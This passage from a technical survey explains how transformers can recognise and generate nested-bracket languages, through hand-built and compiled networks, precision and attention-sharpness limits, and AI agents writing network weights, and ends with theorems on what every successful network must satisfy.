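The head reads "(", which is the last unclosed bracket. All three terms are necessary. Without the depth term, the head would read "[" because it is the more recent opening bracket. Without the openness term, the closing bracket at position 3 would read itself. This example does not need the position term, but "[](" does, because both of its opening brackets have depth 1.

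The second MLP turns the result into a prediction. Another opening bracket is legal if the depth is below D and enough symbols remain to close it and all the brackets already open. In the example, one bracket is open and only one symbol remains, so the next symbol must be ")". With a higher maximum length, "(" and "[" would also be legal.

The output layer picks out the correct closing bracket by comparing type codes. With four types, for example, the last unclosed bracket might have the code 10. The MLP passes on this code and its complement, 01, and the output weights for each closing bracket contain that bracket's code and complement. The dot product counts the bits that agree, so the correct bracket scores 2 and the others at most 1. Opening brackets also score 2 when they are legal. If the head attends to the start marker, no bracket is open and the string may end.

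A third layer makes the network a recogniser. In this version, the first MLP also flags any depth below zero or above D. In the second layer, each closing bracket attends to the most recent opening bracket one level deeper than itself, and the layer compares their types. The third layer collects the errors.

### How sharp the attention has to be

Although Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network, only its first layer uses attention that softmax can produce exactly. The head that finds the last unclosed bracket uses hard attention, so *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* describes the design as a mixture of soft and average-hard attention.

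In the small example, an ordinary softmax would do reasonably well. The scores 82.25, 74.05 and 80.75 become weights of about 82%, 0.02% and 18%, so most of the attention still goes to "(". Longer strings are harder because the scores of opening brackets at the same depth differ only in the term j/n. The earlier bracket has to close before the later one can open, so they are at least two positions apart and the smallest difference is 2/n.

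The string "[][]…[](" with 999 symbols and n = 1,000 shows the effect. The last unclosed bracket is "(", but the 499 brackets competing with it for attention are all square. Softmax gives "(" only about 0.3% of the weight and the square brackets nearly all the rest, so the network would predict "]" instead of ")".

Multiplying all the scores by a factor λ sharpens the attention. In a long string of this kind, the competitors' weights relative to the correct bracket are r, r², r³ and so on, with r = exp(−2λ/n). The correct bracket's share is then about 1 − r. To keep the error below ε, the builder needs

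λ ≥ (n/2) ln(1/ε).

For n = 1,000 and an error of 1%, λ is about 2,300. With D = 10, the largest scores are about 2,000 before scaling and over four million after it, which exceeds the standard 16-bit floating-point maximum of 65,504.

Rounding in a later MLP lets the network tolerate a larger error, but λ still has to grow in proportion to n. The (D + 1)-layer recogniser has the same problem because its neighbouring positions differ by only 1/n. For that network, Yao and colleagues propose a factor of order n log(nD) and then round each attention weight to a multiple of a small fraction of 1/n.

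A single set of weights can work for strings of every length if the positional encoding grows instead. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* breaks ties with the term −1/j, which favours later positions, and multiplies the scores at position i by i², which the positional encoding supplies. Either way, some quantity in the network must grow with string length, so a trained transformer with bounded encodings and fixed weights could follow this design only up to a certain length.

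### Memory and precision

Both networks need only on the order of log k numbers per position in each layer, just enough to identify one of k bracket types. Yao and colleagues compare this with recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and must encode the whole stack of open brackets in a single state. D open brackets of k types can form k^D different stacks, so the memory has to grow like D log k, and earlier research had shown that a recurrent network can work with that much. The two-layer transformer avoids the factor D because the brackets stay at their own positions and it retrieves only the one it needs.

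However, the transformer stores a vector for every symbol, so its total storage grows with the string's length n. Its running time grows with the square of n, while the recurrent network's grows in proportion to n. The transformer also needs numbers with on the order of log n bits, while the recurrent network needs only a fixed number of bits.

The precision theorem for hard attention rules out any precision that grows more slowly than log n. If each number has few bits, a layer can produce only a small set of different vectors. An adversary can then fix a few symbols in the string so that each head finds its highest-scoring vectors at those positions, whatever the other symbols are. The adversary repeats this for each layer. If the number of bits grows more slowly than log n, fixing 1% of the symbols is enough for long strings, and the network can no longer detect an error among the other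 99%. The fixed symbols form short blocks such as "()" and "[()]", so the argument works even when the depth limit is two.

However, the theorem depends on how hard attention breaks ties. If the left head picks the rightmost of the tied positions and the right head picks the leftmost, the (D + 1)-layer recogniser no longer needs the term j/n, because a score of −m_j is enough to direct each head to the nearest unmatched symbol. The remaining numbers are all single bits, whatever the length of the string, so the lower bound cannot apply to heads that break ties by position.

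This agrees with a later result, cited in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, that hard-attention transformers with masks, tie-breaking by position and no positional encoding recognise exactly the star-free regular languages. These are the languages that a finite-memory machine can recognise without counting in cycles, which it would need to do to tell odd numbers from even ones. Every Dyck-(k, D) language is star-free. But softmax does not break ties, so real transformers cannot directly use this method to avoid the precision bound.

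### Removing the depth limit

The two-layer generator also works without a depth limit if the builder replaces D with the maximum length n, since no string can be deeper than it is long. The directions for neighbouring depths are then only about 1/n apart, so their dot products fall short of 1 by order 1/n². The position term has to shrink from j/n to j/n³ to stay below this gap. The positional encoding supplies i/n³, i/n and n.

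Hahn proved that networks whose sensitivity to small changes stays bounded cannot model unlimited nesting perfectly. His result does not apply to this network because layer normalisation can amplify a small difference by a factor that grows with n. Yao and colleagues doubt that training would produce this version.

The softmax requirement also becomes much stricter. The scores of two opening brackets at the same depth can now differ by as little as 2/n³, so for n = 1,000 and an error of 1%, the factor λ rises from about 2,300 to 2.3 billion. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* obtains the same growth from a general theorem, which allows softmax to replace hard attention in this network if the scores are multiplied by a factor of order n³ log n. To apply the theorem, the paper first rewrites the algorithm in S-RASP, a relative of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond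 to parts of a transformer.

### Removing the positional encoding

A positional encoding such as i/n requires the length in advance, which a model generating text does not have. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, replaced it with a start symbol and the causal mask. In their first layer, the start symbol gets the attention score a and every other symbol gets 0. At position i, softmax then gives the start symbol a weight of exp(a)/(exp(a) + i) and the other i symbols together i/(exp(a) + i). Normalising this pair of numbers produces the direction

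( cos φ(i), sin φ(i) )   with   φ(i) = arctan( i / exp(a) ).

With a = 0, the angle is 45° at position 1, 63.4° at position 2 and 71.6° at position 3. It keeps rising towards 90° without reaching it, so every position has its own direction.

Their generator otherwise resembles the one above. The second layer computes the depth, and the third finds the latest position at the current depth that can supply a valid closing bracket. The recogniser has five layers. The first computes positions, and the next two compute depth, which takes two layers because a closing bracket's depth is one lower than its partner's. The fourth compares each closing bracket with the nearest opening bracket at the matching depth, and the fifth combines the results and checks that the final depth is zero.

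| Construction | Task | Layers | Position information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, cancelling pairs | recognise Dyck-(k, D) | D + 1 | i/n and masks in both directions |
| Yao and colleagues, matching depths | generate Dyck-(k, D) | 2 | i/n and causal mask |
| Yao and colleagues, matching depths | generate Dyck-k | 2 | i/n³, i/n, n and causal mask |
| Hayakawa and Sato | generate Dyck-k | 3 | start symbol and causal mask |
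| Hayakawa and Sato | recognise Dyck-k | 5 | start symbol and causal mask |

All five need vectors whose width grows only as log k. For generation, Hayakawa and Sato require their network to reproduce the actual probabilities to any desired accuracy, which is stricter than the fixed probability threshold that Yao and colleagues use.

Hayakawa and Sato's results for Shuffle-Dyck, which can be recognised with a separate counter for each bracket type, show that correct nesting can make prediction easier. In Dyck-k, at most one closing bracket is legal at any time, and about log k bits are enough to identify it. In Shuffle-Dyck, any combination of the k types may be open, and any open type can be closed next, so the network has to distinguish up to 2^k combinations. Hayakawa and Sato prove that the width of any generator for Shuffle-Dyck must grow at least as fast as k/log k, and they build one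 whose width grows linearly with k.

The networks can mostly do without the start symbol. If the first two symbols of a string differ, an extra block can mark the first position. If they are the same, as in "((", averaging cannot distinguish the two positions. Without a start symbol, the paper therefore gives only a seven-layer generator for strings whose first two symbols differ, and a nine-layer recogniser that is correct with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

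These theorems assume numbers with infinite precision, and Hayakawa and Sato leave open whether finite formats would be enough. Precision matters for their position signal because, with a = 0, the angles for positions 999 and 1,000 differ by only about a millionth of a radian, and the gap between neighboring positions shrinks as the inverse square of the position. A larger a would spread distant positions further apart but bring early ones closer together.

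Their generator, like the two-layer one, also relies on normalisation inside the MLP. To see whether this placement harms ordinary language modelling, Hayakawa and Sato trained models with 124 million parameters on two text collections, one run per setting. They measured perplexity, for which lower values mean better predictions:

| Normalisation | WikiText-103 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| after each step, as in the original transformer | 19.11 | 20.82 |
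| before each step, as in most current models | 19.44 | 20.83 |
| inside the MLP | 19.17 | 21.32 |
| none | 21.25 | 22.72 |

The unusual placement did little harm at this size, so the design is workable outside the proof. But the test does not show that models with the usual placement could implement the same construction.

In 2024, Hayakawa and Sato also trained transformers on Dyck-8 strings of up to 700 symbols, with and without positional encodings. The models with encodings were more accurate at those lengths. On strings of 701 to 840 symbols, their accuracy dropped sharply, while the models without encodings lost only a little. Leaving out the start symbol made no noticeable difference, even though the hand-built networks without one have many more layers and work on fewer strings.

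## Compilers and AI agents that write weights

Each network so far began as an algorithm in words, which its builders then translated into matrices by hand. Mistakes are easy to make in that translation, as the sign error in the depth-two network showed, and larger algorithms need far more weights. Researchers have increasingly handed this work to programming languages, compilers and, in 2026, AI agents.

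### RASP and C-RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a language whose programs work on sequences with one entry for each input position. A program can transform these sequences in three ways:

- An elementwise operation computes each entry from other entries at the same position, like an MLP.
- `select` compares every position with every other and returns a table of true and false values, which marks the positions that each position reads. It corresponds to the attention pattern.
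- `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of values, and gives each position the average of the values it selected, like the output of an attention head.

The program below checks Dyck-1. It is a simplified version of the one Weiss and colleagues wrote for Shuffle-Dyck with two bracket types.

```
before   = select(indices, indices, <=)
opens    = aggregate(before, 1 if tokens == "(" else 0)
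closes   = aggregate(before, 1 if tokens == ")" else 0)
balance  = opens - closes

all      = select(1, 1, ==)
had_neg  = aggregate(all, 1 if balance < 0 else 0) > 0
last     = select(indices, length - 1, ==)
end_zero = aggregate(last, 1 if balance == 0 else 0) == 1
dyck1    = end_zero and not had_neg
```

On the string "())(", `balance` takes the values 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, the same averages that the first layer of the hand-built Dyck-1 network computes. The program then turns the −1/3 into a 1 and the other values into 0, and averages over the whole string to get 1/4. `had_neg` is therefore true, and the program rejects the string.

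Turning −1/3 into 1 was the hardest part of the hand-built network, but it takes only one elementwise operation in RASP. Weiss and colleagues leave elementwise operations unrestricted because a large enough MLP can approximate almost any function. But the hand-built network showed that a fixed MLP can do this step only up to some maximum length. So even if a RASP program is correct for every length, there may be no single set of weights that works for every length.

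RASP is otherwise as restricted as a transformer. Whether one position selects another can depend only on those two positions, and the number of steps in a loop can't depend on the input, so the textbook stack program has no direct translation. The RASP compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs. For Shuffle-Dyck with two bracket types, it gives two layers and three heads, the same as the network Bhattamishra and colleagues built by hand.

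Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers of the size their programs called for. One task was to count, for each symbol, how many distinct symbols occur as often as it does in the string. A two-layer network reached 99.9% accuracy, with attention patterns much like the program's. But training had rewarded it for copying those patterns as well as for correct answers, so the result shows that gradient descent can reach the programmed solution when guided towards it. Without that extra reward, trained networks only occasionally found it. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the resemblance varied between tasks and was only partial for reversing a string.

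C-RASP, the language of Yang and Chiang, has no `select`. A program can only count the positions so far that meet some condition, compare counts, and combine the yes-or-no results. Their seven-line program for Dyck-1 amounts to this:

```
opens(i)    = number of positions j ≤ i that hold "("
closes(i)   = number of positions j ≤ i that hold ")"
negative(i) = opens(i) < closes(i)
errors(i)   = number of positions j ≤ i where negative(j) is true
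no_error(i) = (errors(i) = 0)
balanced(i) = (opens(i) = closes(i))
dyck1(i)    = no_error(i) and balanced(i)
```

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| negative | no | no | yes | no |
| errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dyck1 | no | yes | no | no |

The last row shows whether each prefix is accepted, and only "()" is. The restriction lets Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program translates into a softmax transformer whose weights do not depend on the length of the string. Amplification by layer normalisation makes this possible. The restriction also means that C-RASP has no operation for fetching the symbol at one chosen position, which the two-layer network for several bracket types does to find the last unclosed bracket. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) restricts RASP differently,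 in connection with a conjecture that trained transformers achieve length generalisation on the tasks that have short programs.

### How Tracr turns a program into weights

The RASP compiler gives the size of a network but not its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that produces the weights as well. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". With "(" in place of "x", this is the `opens` line of the RASP program above. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

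1. It traces the program and builds a graph with one node for each operation. In the example, one node tests whether a symbol is "x" and the next averages the results.
2. It lists the values that each node could produce. The lists are finite because the user sets the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance.
3. It translates each node separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which acts as a lookup table for symbols and as a piecewise linear approximation for numbers. A `select` becomes the query and key matrices of an attention head, and the matching `aggregate` becomes the matrices that carry the values.
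4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that each one comes after everything it depends on. The method is a rule of thumb and sometimes uses more layers than necessary.
5. It gives every variable its own coordinates, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them throughout the network.
6. It merges the pieces that share a layer and writes out the matrices.

The compiled example uses vectors with 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, including a start symbol and a constant 1, and the other two hold the result of the "x" test and the running fraction. Step 5 produces a layout like the one in the table for the hand-built Dyck-1 network. Because of step 2, a compiled model has a maximum input length, like the hand-built network with fixed thresholds.

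Tracr needs a start symbol, cannot combine two `select` tables with "and" or "or", and leaves out layer normalisation. Lindner and colleagues could still compile every task in the RASP paper after rewriting a few programs, and their examples include a checker for nested brackets. Larger programs can become numerically unstable. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes meeting this problem when using Tracr to build a transformer that computes a cryptographic hash function, and going back to writing each weight by hand.

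### Compiled models as tests for interpretability tools

Researchers have tools for working out how a trained network computes its answers, but they usually have no known correct explanation to check the results against. If a probe finds a quantity like depth in a model's activations, they cannot look up whether the model uses it. With a compiled model they can, because the program lists every variable and every step that uses it. Lindner and colleagues proposed using compiled models to test methods that trace an output back to parts of the input, methods that alter activations to find out which ones matter, and probes. Huang and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from trained weights to a program.

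Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Most of them are zero, and each variable has its own coordinates. Trained networks often pack more features into a vector than it has coordinates, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A tool that looks for one variable per coordinate could therefore get a perfect score on compiled models and fail on trained ones.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledged that their models were sparse and not necessarily realistic, and tried compressing them. They inserted one matrix that compresses the long vectors into shorter ones each time a layer writes and expands them again each time a layer reads. They trained only this matrix, using gradient descent and penalizing changes to the output or the intermediate results. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. Compression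 makes the vectors more realistic, but the other weights still come from the compiler.

In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues went further by training new networks to follow a compiled program. During training, they ran the network on two inputs and copied one component's activations from the first run into the second. The program determined how the output should change, and gradient descent reduced the difference between that and the network's actual output. They also swapped the activations of components that should have no role, and penalised any effect on the output. The finished weights are much closer to those of an ordinary trained network, but the researchers still know what each component does. This largely answers the objection for the purpose of scoring tools. It doesn't show whether training would find the program unaided, because the program was part of the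 training signal, as in the counting experiment by Weiss and colleagues.

A third reply is that two networks may share a mechanism even if their weights look different. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a test for this that does not require anyone to describe the mechanism first. The test creates variants of each model by altering components that do not affect its behaviour. It then measures how often a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer, and 1 if each is closer equally often.

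They tried the test on a task with known solutions, deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six RASP solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to produce 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between variants of the same solution, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test also separated two families of pretrained language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task for which earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. In principle, the same comparison could show whether a trained bracket model shares its mechanism with a hand-built one. But producing variants of the trained model requires knowing which of its components do not matter, and finding that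 out is a large part of interpreting it.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, November 2026) uses Tracr to show that two networks can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. Lžičař compiled two programs for the rule "the previous symbol is a and the current symbol is b". One tests the rule directly, while the other first computes "previous is a" and "current is b" as separate variables and then combines them. The two networks agree at all 98 output positions across all 30 strings of one to four symbols.

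The networks respond differently to interference with their internal steps. At four intermediate steps, Lžičař removed the pair of directions that the compiler uses for that step, which changed 17.3% of the outputs. He then checked which candidate pairs could account for the change. The compiler's own pair left almost no error, while the other pairs named in the program left a relative error of at least 0.67. The best of 500 random pairs left an error of only 0.009 to 0.058. At the final step of each program, every random pair did as well as the compiler's. The test uses the compiler's record of where each variable is, so it can compare proposed mechanisms but cannot discover one in a trained network.

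### Hard-coding language tasks by hand

While Weiss and colleagues were developing RASP, a forum user called MadHatter was independently writing transformer weights for language tasks. In a post called *Teaser*, MadHatter reported crude English-to-French translation on about 150 sentences, grammaticality classification on a couple of hundred, and some sentiment analysis. MadHatter hoped that a model whose every weight has a stated purpose would make language models' misunderstandings easier to predict.

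One commenter on *Teaser* had hand-coded a network for a reinforcement learning task on a grid. The hand-coded weights chose the best action every time, but gradient descent later learned a very different algorithm. Part of the reason was that the commenter had only required the right action to score highest, so the scores of different actions were often nearly equal. The loss function, which measures error during training, pushed the scores apart even where this didn't change the choice. The commenter advised also looking inside the trained network to see whether it uses a similar algorithm.

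In the hand-built network for Dyck-1, the signal of a bracket error can be tiny, which is enough for a proof. But loss functions usually reward confident answers, so training may favor networks in which errors produce larger signals, even if their algorithms are harder to write down.

MadHatter agreed with the advice and added that MLPs in the hand-coded models were mostly useful for "and" and "or" conditions, but that gradient descent might well find uses for them that no programmer has thought of. Coding by hand can show that a component can do a particular job, but not what else it can do.

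### AI agents as weight writers

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that general-purpose language models could read and write the weights of other networks without gradient descent, a practice they called weight-space programming. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) summarises their results, which include small game-playing networks written from scratch that outperformed trained ones. Editing 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper cautions that such an edit may come from search rather than understanding. An edit can also remove an obstacle, such as a tendency to get stuck in loops, that had been hiding a skill the model already had.

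In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) tested whether an agent could add an ability that a model lacked. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, worked on two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. It added attention heads and MLP neurons to existing layers, behind gates that are exactly zero unless the prompt matches a trigger. It could run the model 50 times per session, on up to 512 prompts each time, but could not backpropagate through the model or fit weights to example answers.

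For multiplication, the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits. The modules it wrote were 100% accurate on the sealed test at the longer lengths, up to 20 digits. One of them has 100 attention heads and 6,252 neurons. Rivadeneira Quintero also trained the same models on the same practice material with LoRA, a low-compute form of gradient training that adds small matrices to a model, and these reached at most 2.1%. Modules for six reasoning tasks, combined in one network, raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark from 19.95 to 41.05, compared with about 35 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The modifications did not change the model's predictions on a million tokens of unrelated text.

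For multiplication and some other tasks, the agent had a manual describing designs from earlier sessions. For two tasks it had to find the algorithm itself, and one of these, evaluating logical expressions, involves nested brackets. A module for this task works through the parentheses one level at a time, rather like the recogniser that cancels bracket pairs in rounds. Five of the 50 sessions in this stage ended after 12 hours without a module, and 4 of the 45 finished modules had small side effects.

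The addition modules have the same kind of limit as many hand-built networks. If the two digits in a column add up to 9, the column passes on a carry only if it receives one, so the result depends on the columns to its right. The modules can track this dependence across only a fixed number of columns, and a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can cause an error. Random numbers rarely contain runs that long, so every module was still 100% accurate on the test, which went up to 30 digits.

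*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compares models on 42 such tasks. The target networks range from game controllers with 2,000 parameters to language models with 7 billion. A score between 0 and 1 measures how well the agent did the task, with deductions for damage to other abilities, large edits and extra runs of the network. For example, if other abilities fall by 10%, the score falls by 20%.

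| Task group | Tasks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 10 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a network | 13 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 tasks) |
| Telling impossible edits from hard ones | 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 6 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing a network without data | 8 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

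These are lower bounds, because runs flagged by an automatic audit count as zero until a person reviews them. The best models can write a working game-playing network without ever running it. They are much worse at repairing networks, where they have to work with whatever training left behind instead of starting from zeros and deciding what every number means. No agent's repair of a language model came close to a gradient-fitted one, and on impossible edits the Claude models do about as well as guessing.

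When language models could choose the architecture, they did not write transformers. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three language models to build networks that answer multiple-choice science questions, with only ten labelled examples. All three wrote facts as sentences and converted each one into a row of a sparse table, which a fixed procedure searches for the best match. Claude Opus 5.5's first table had under a million parameters and answered 50.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. When the same model had to write the weights of a small two-layer transformer, accuracy was 36.1%. Pretrained models are still much more accurate, with a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B reaching 82.1%.

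Ok and Lee attribute the choice to the writer's need to correct mistakes. The writer can trace each wrong answer from the table to a particular row, and deleting a row changes only about one other answer. Gradient descent needs neither property, because it adjusts all the weights together without using what any of them means.

Even when agents write transformers, the weights look like compiler output. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 transformers that language models had written for language tasks. In total, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 95% of the nonzero ones were small integers or powers of two. The paper suggests that the models first work out a program and then express it in weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) supports this with an experiment on three simple video games, in which models could write a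 strategy as Python code before they could write it as weights.

If that is right, written weights show which programs a language model can devise and encode, whereas gradient descent does not start from a program. In the multiplication experiment, for example, a written module succeeded where gradient training on the same practice material failed almost completely. This comparison is limited because the agent could add gated heads and use high-precision arithmetic, while LoRA could only make small adjustments to existing matrices. A larger network trained on more data might therefore still learn to multiply, by the agent's method or another.

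## What must be true of every network that solves the task

Weights written by a person, a compiler or an AI agent give only one network that solves the task, and training may find another. To predict anything about trained models, researchers need theorems about a whole class of networks. They can prove that every network in the class lacks some ability, as Hahn did for brackets in 2019, or find a condition that every successful network must meet, as Wen and colleagues did in 2023.

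### Hahn's limits

The hard-attention theorem in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* covers networks in which each head reads exactly one position. For any such network and any long enough string, an adversary can fix a small share of the symbols, say 10%, so that the output depends on at most c of the rest, where c does not grow with the string's length. As in the precision theorem for hard attention, the fixed symbols attract the attention of every head, layer by layer. But Hahn's theorem assumes no limit on precision, and the MLPs may compute any function.

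This rules out parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer, but flipping an ignored bit leaves the output the same.

The proof for Dyck-1 needs one more step. If a string of 1,000 symbols starts with 200 "(" and ends with 200 ")", the adversary can fix up to 100 more symbols and leave at least 500 free. The 200 open brackets at the start keep the adversary's choices from pushing the depth below zero, so the free symbols still decide whether the string is correct. The network reads only c of them, so it must make mistakes once strings are long enough. The same is true of any hard-attention network for more bracket types.

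This argument does not work under a depth limit, because 200 open brackets would exceed the limit. The network that cancels pairs in D + 1 layers can therefore use hard attention without contradicting the theorem.

Hahn bounds the influence of a single symbol in softmax attention. If every attention score lies between −A and A, no position in an input of n symbols can get a weight above about exp(2A)/n. With A = 2, this limit is 5.5% for 1,000 symbols and 0.055% for 100,000. Hahn also assumes the other steps are Lipschitz, meaning they can enlarge a difference only by a bounded factor. Replacing any symbol except the last then changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n.

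Now compare "([][]…[]" with "[[][]…[]". They differ in one symbol, but the first allows ")" next and the second allows "]". As the strings grow, the network's predictions for the two become almost equal, so it can do no better than toss a coin between the closing brackets. For strings from a simple random grammar, Hahn shows that the loss stays above the best possible value by at least

P₀ · (1 − p) · log 2.

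Here P₀ is a lower bound on how often a prefix ends in a closing bracket while another bracket is still open, 1 − p is the probability that the next symbol closes that bracket, and log 2 is the loss from the coin toss. The two example strings never go deeper than two, so the argument still holds under any depth limit of two or more. For parity, the loss rises to chance level.

The softmax result limits how confident a network can be, but does not rule out a network that is right every time by a tiny margin. Hahn points out that proving limits on accuracy would have settled a major open problem in complexity theory. Both results are also asymptotic. For any maximum length, some network is accurate on every string up to that length.

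### How later constructions avoid the limits

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer softmax network that recognises parity at every length, confirming that the softmax limit allows perfect accuracy. On strings of even length n, the network's output clears the decision threshold by only about 1/n², so as n grows its loss approaches one bit per string, the same as random guessing.

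They then removed this weakness too by adding one layer that uses layer normalisation to amplify the output, as in the counting network for Dyck-1. If the normalisation constant is exactly zero, this makes any recogniser that already uses such normalisation as confident as the builder likes. With the usual small positive constant, normalisation is Lipschitz again, so Hahn's bound applies.

Chiang and Cholak also tried multiplying all attention scores by log n, which keeps softmax attention from spreading too thinly over long strings. If one of 1,000 positions scores 1 higher than the others, it then gets about 50% of the weight instead of 0.27%, and its share stays near 50% as the string grows.

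| Assumption in Hahn's proofs | Construction that drops it |
|---|---|
| Each head reads one position | Dyck-1 network with uniform attention |
| Nesting has no limit (hard-attention proof) | Network that cancels pairs in D + 1 layers |
| The network must be confident | Dyck-1 network of Yang and colleagues, which leaves the final comparison with zero to an external check |
| Every step is Lipschitz | Counting network with amplification by layer normalisation |
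| Attention scores stay bounded | Depth-matching network with scores that grow with length |

Chiang and Cholak conclude that recognising a language, achieving low loss on it and learning it are separate questions. They consider loss a poor measure of what a transformer can express, because the loss can depend on a detail as small as the normalisation constant.

### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues studied two-layer networks that predict the next symbol of Dyck-(k, D). They assumed a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. For "([]", the second layer receives the vectors e("(", 1), e("[", 2) and e("]", 1), where e is the first layer's output for a given type and depth. The second layer receives no information about positions or neighbouring symbols.

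In their second layer, normalisation comes directly after the attention step, before the residual connection adds the position's own vector. Normalising cancels the division in softmax, so the calculation can use a plain sum. If a is the bracket that reads and b is one of the brackets it reads from, then b contributes

```
u(a, b) = P exp( e(b)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q e(a) ) W_V e(b),
```

where P subtracts the mean of the entries. The layer adds up these vectors over all visible positions, scales the sum to length 1, adds e(a) and passes the result to an MLP.

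A matched pair has no effect on which brackets may come later, so its two contributions should cancel. This leads to the balance condition:

```
( e(open_i, d) − e(close_i, d−1) )ᵀ  W_Kᵀ W_Q  ( e(a) − e(a′) )  =  0
```

The formula must hold for every bracket type i, every depth d, and any two closing brackets a and a′ that leave at least one bracket open. Multiplying it out shows that the difference between the attention scores for an opening bracket and its partner must be the same whether the attention comes from a or a′.

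If this gap is always g, the value matrix can give the closing bracket −exp(g) times its partner's vector, and the pair cancels whichever bracket attends to it. If the gap varied between attending brackets, a value matrix that cancelled the pair for one would leave a remainder for another.

Wen and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary for a network that predicts optimally at every length, provided that the normalisation constant is zero and each bracket's value vector is nonzero after its mean is subtracted. The condition is also sufficient in a weaker sense. If the first layer's vectors are linearly independent and the attention scores satisfy the condition, there is a value matrix and a six-layer MLP, with width growing like k²D², that make the network optimal.

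### Inserting ever more pairs

The proof of necessity resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool for showing that a finite-memory machine cannot recognise a language. The prefixes "([]" and "[[]" require different closing brackets, and inserting β copies of "()" after the first bracket of each does not change the correct predictions.

A minimal first layer gives each old bracket the same vector as before, because its type and depth are the same. Every inserted pair therefore adds the same vector S to the sum that the final "]" receives:

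v + βS   for the first prefix,   v′ + βS   for the second.

If S is not zero, repeated additions of S eventually outweigh v and v′, and after normalisation both sums point almost exactly along S. For example, let v = (1, 0), v′ = (0, 1) and S = (0.1, 0.1). The angle between the two sums starts at 90° and falls to 37° after 10 pairs, 5.5° after 100 and 0.6° after 1,000. A continuous MLP must then give nearly the same prediction for both prefixes, although one needs ")" and the other "]", so S must be zero.

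The condition on attention scores follows from this. If the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel, they have equal lengths, and taking logarithms gives

score of opening bracket − score of partner = ln( ‖P W_V e(close_i, d−1)‖ / ‖P W_V e(open_i, d)‖ ).

The reader a does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gap on the left must be the same for every reader.

### The approximate version

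Training never reaches the exact optimum and only ever uses strings of limited length. Wen and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for a Lipschitz MLP and strings of length N, where N is greater than 8D. If the error is small enough, then

‖S‖ ≤ (C/N) · P_signal

for every kind of matched pair. P_signal is the length of the summed vector for a short reference prefix, one with a few unclosed brackets followed by a single matched pair. It measures how strong the useful signal is. The factor 1/N makes sense because a string of length N has room for nearly N/2 matched pairs, whose remainders can add up.

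The average squared error is "small enough" only if it is below ε · (q(1−q)/k²)^N, where q is the probability of another opening bracket and k is the number of bracket types. With two types, q = 1/2 and N = 40, the factor multiplying ε is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. This bound ensures that even the rarest prefix has an error of at most ε, but no test on sampled strings could confirm that a trained model meets it. A corollary extends the approximate condition to networks that minimise the loss with a small enough penalty on large weights, provided that the minimal first layer stays fixed and the optimiser finds the minimum.

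Wen and colleagues argue that a similar balance condition is still necessary when normalisation comes after the residual connection, but that it is generally no longer sufficient for strings of every length. Once the matched pairs cancel, the averaged remainder shrinks as the string gets longer while the position's own vector does not, so normalising their sum cannot recover the remainder.

### Solving brackets with uniform attention

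Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition because all its scores are zero. The values and the MLP then have to solve the task without help from the attention scores. Wen and colleagues showed that they can do this for strings of any length, using a causal mask and a start symbol but no positional encoding.

The first layer turns each depth into a direction by averaging and normalising, much as in the depth-matching network. An MLP converts this direction and the bracket's type into the vector that the second layer needs.

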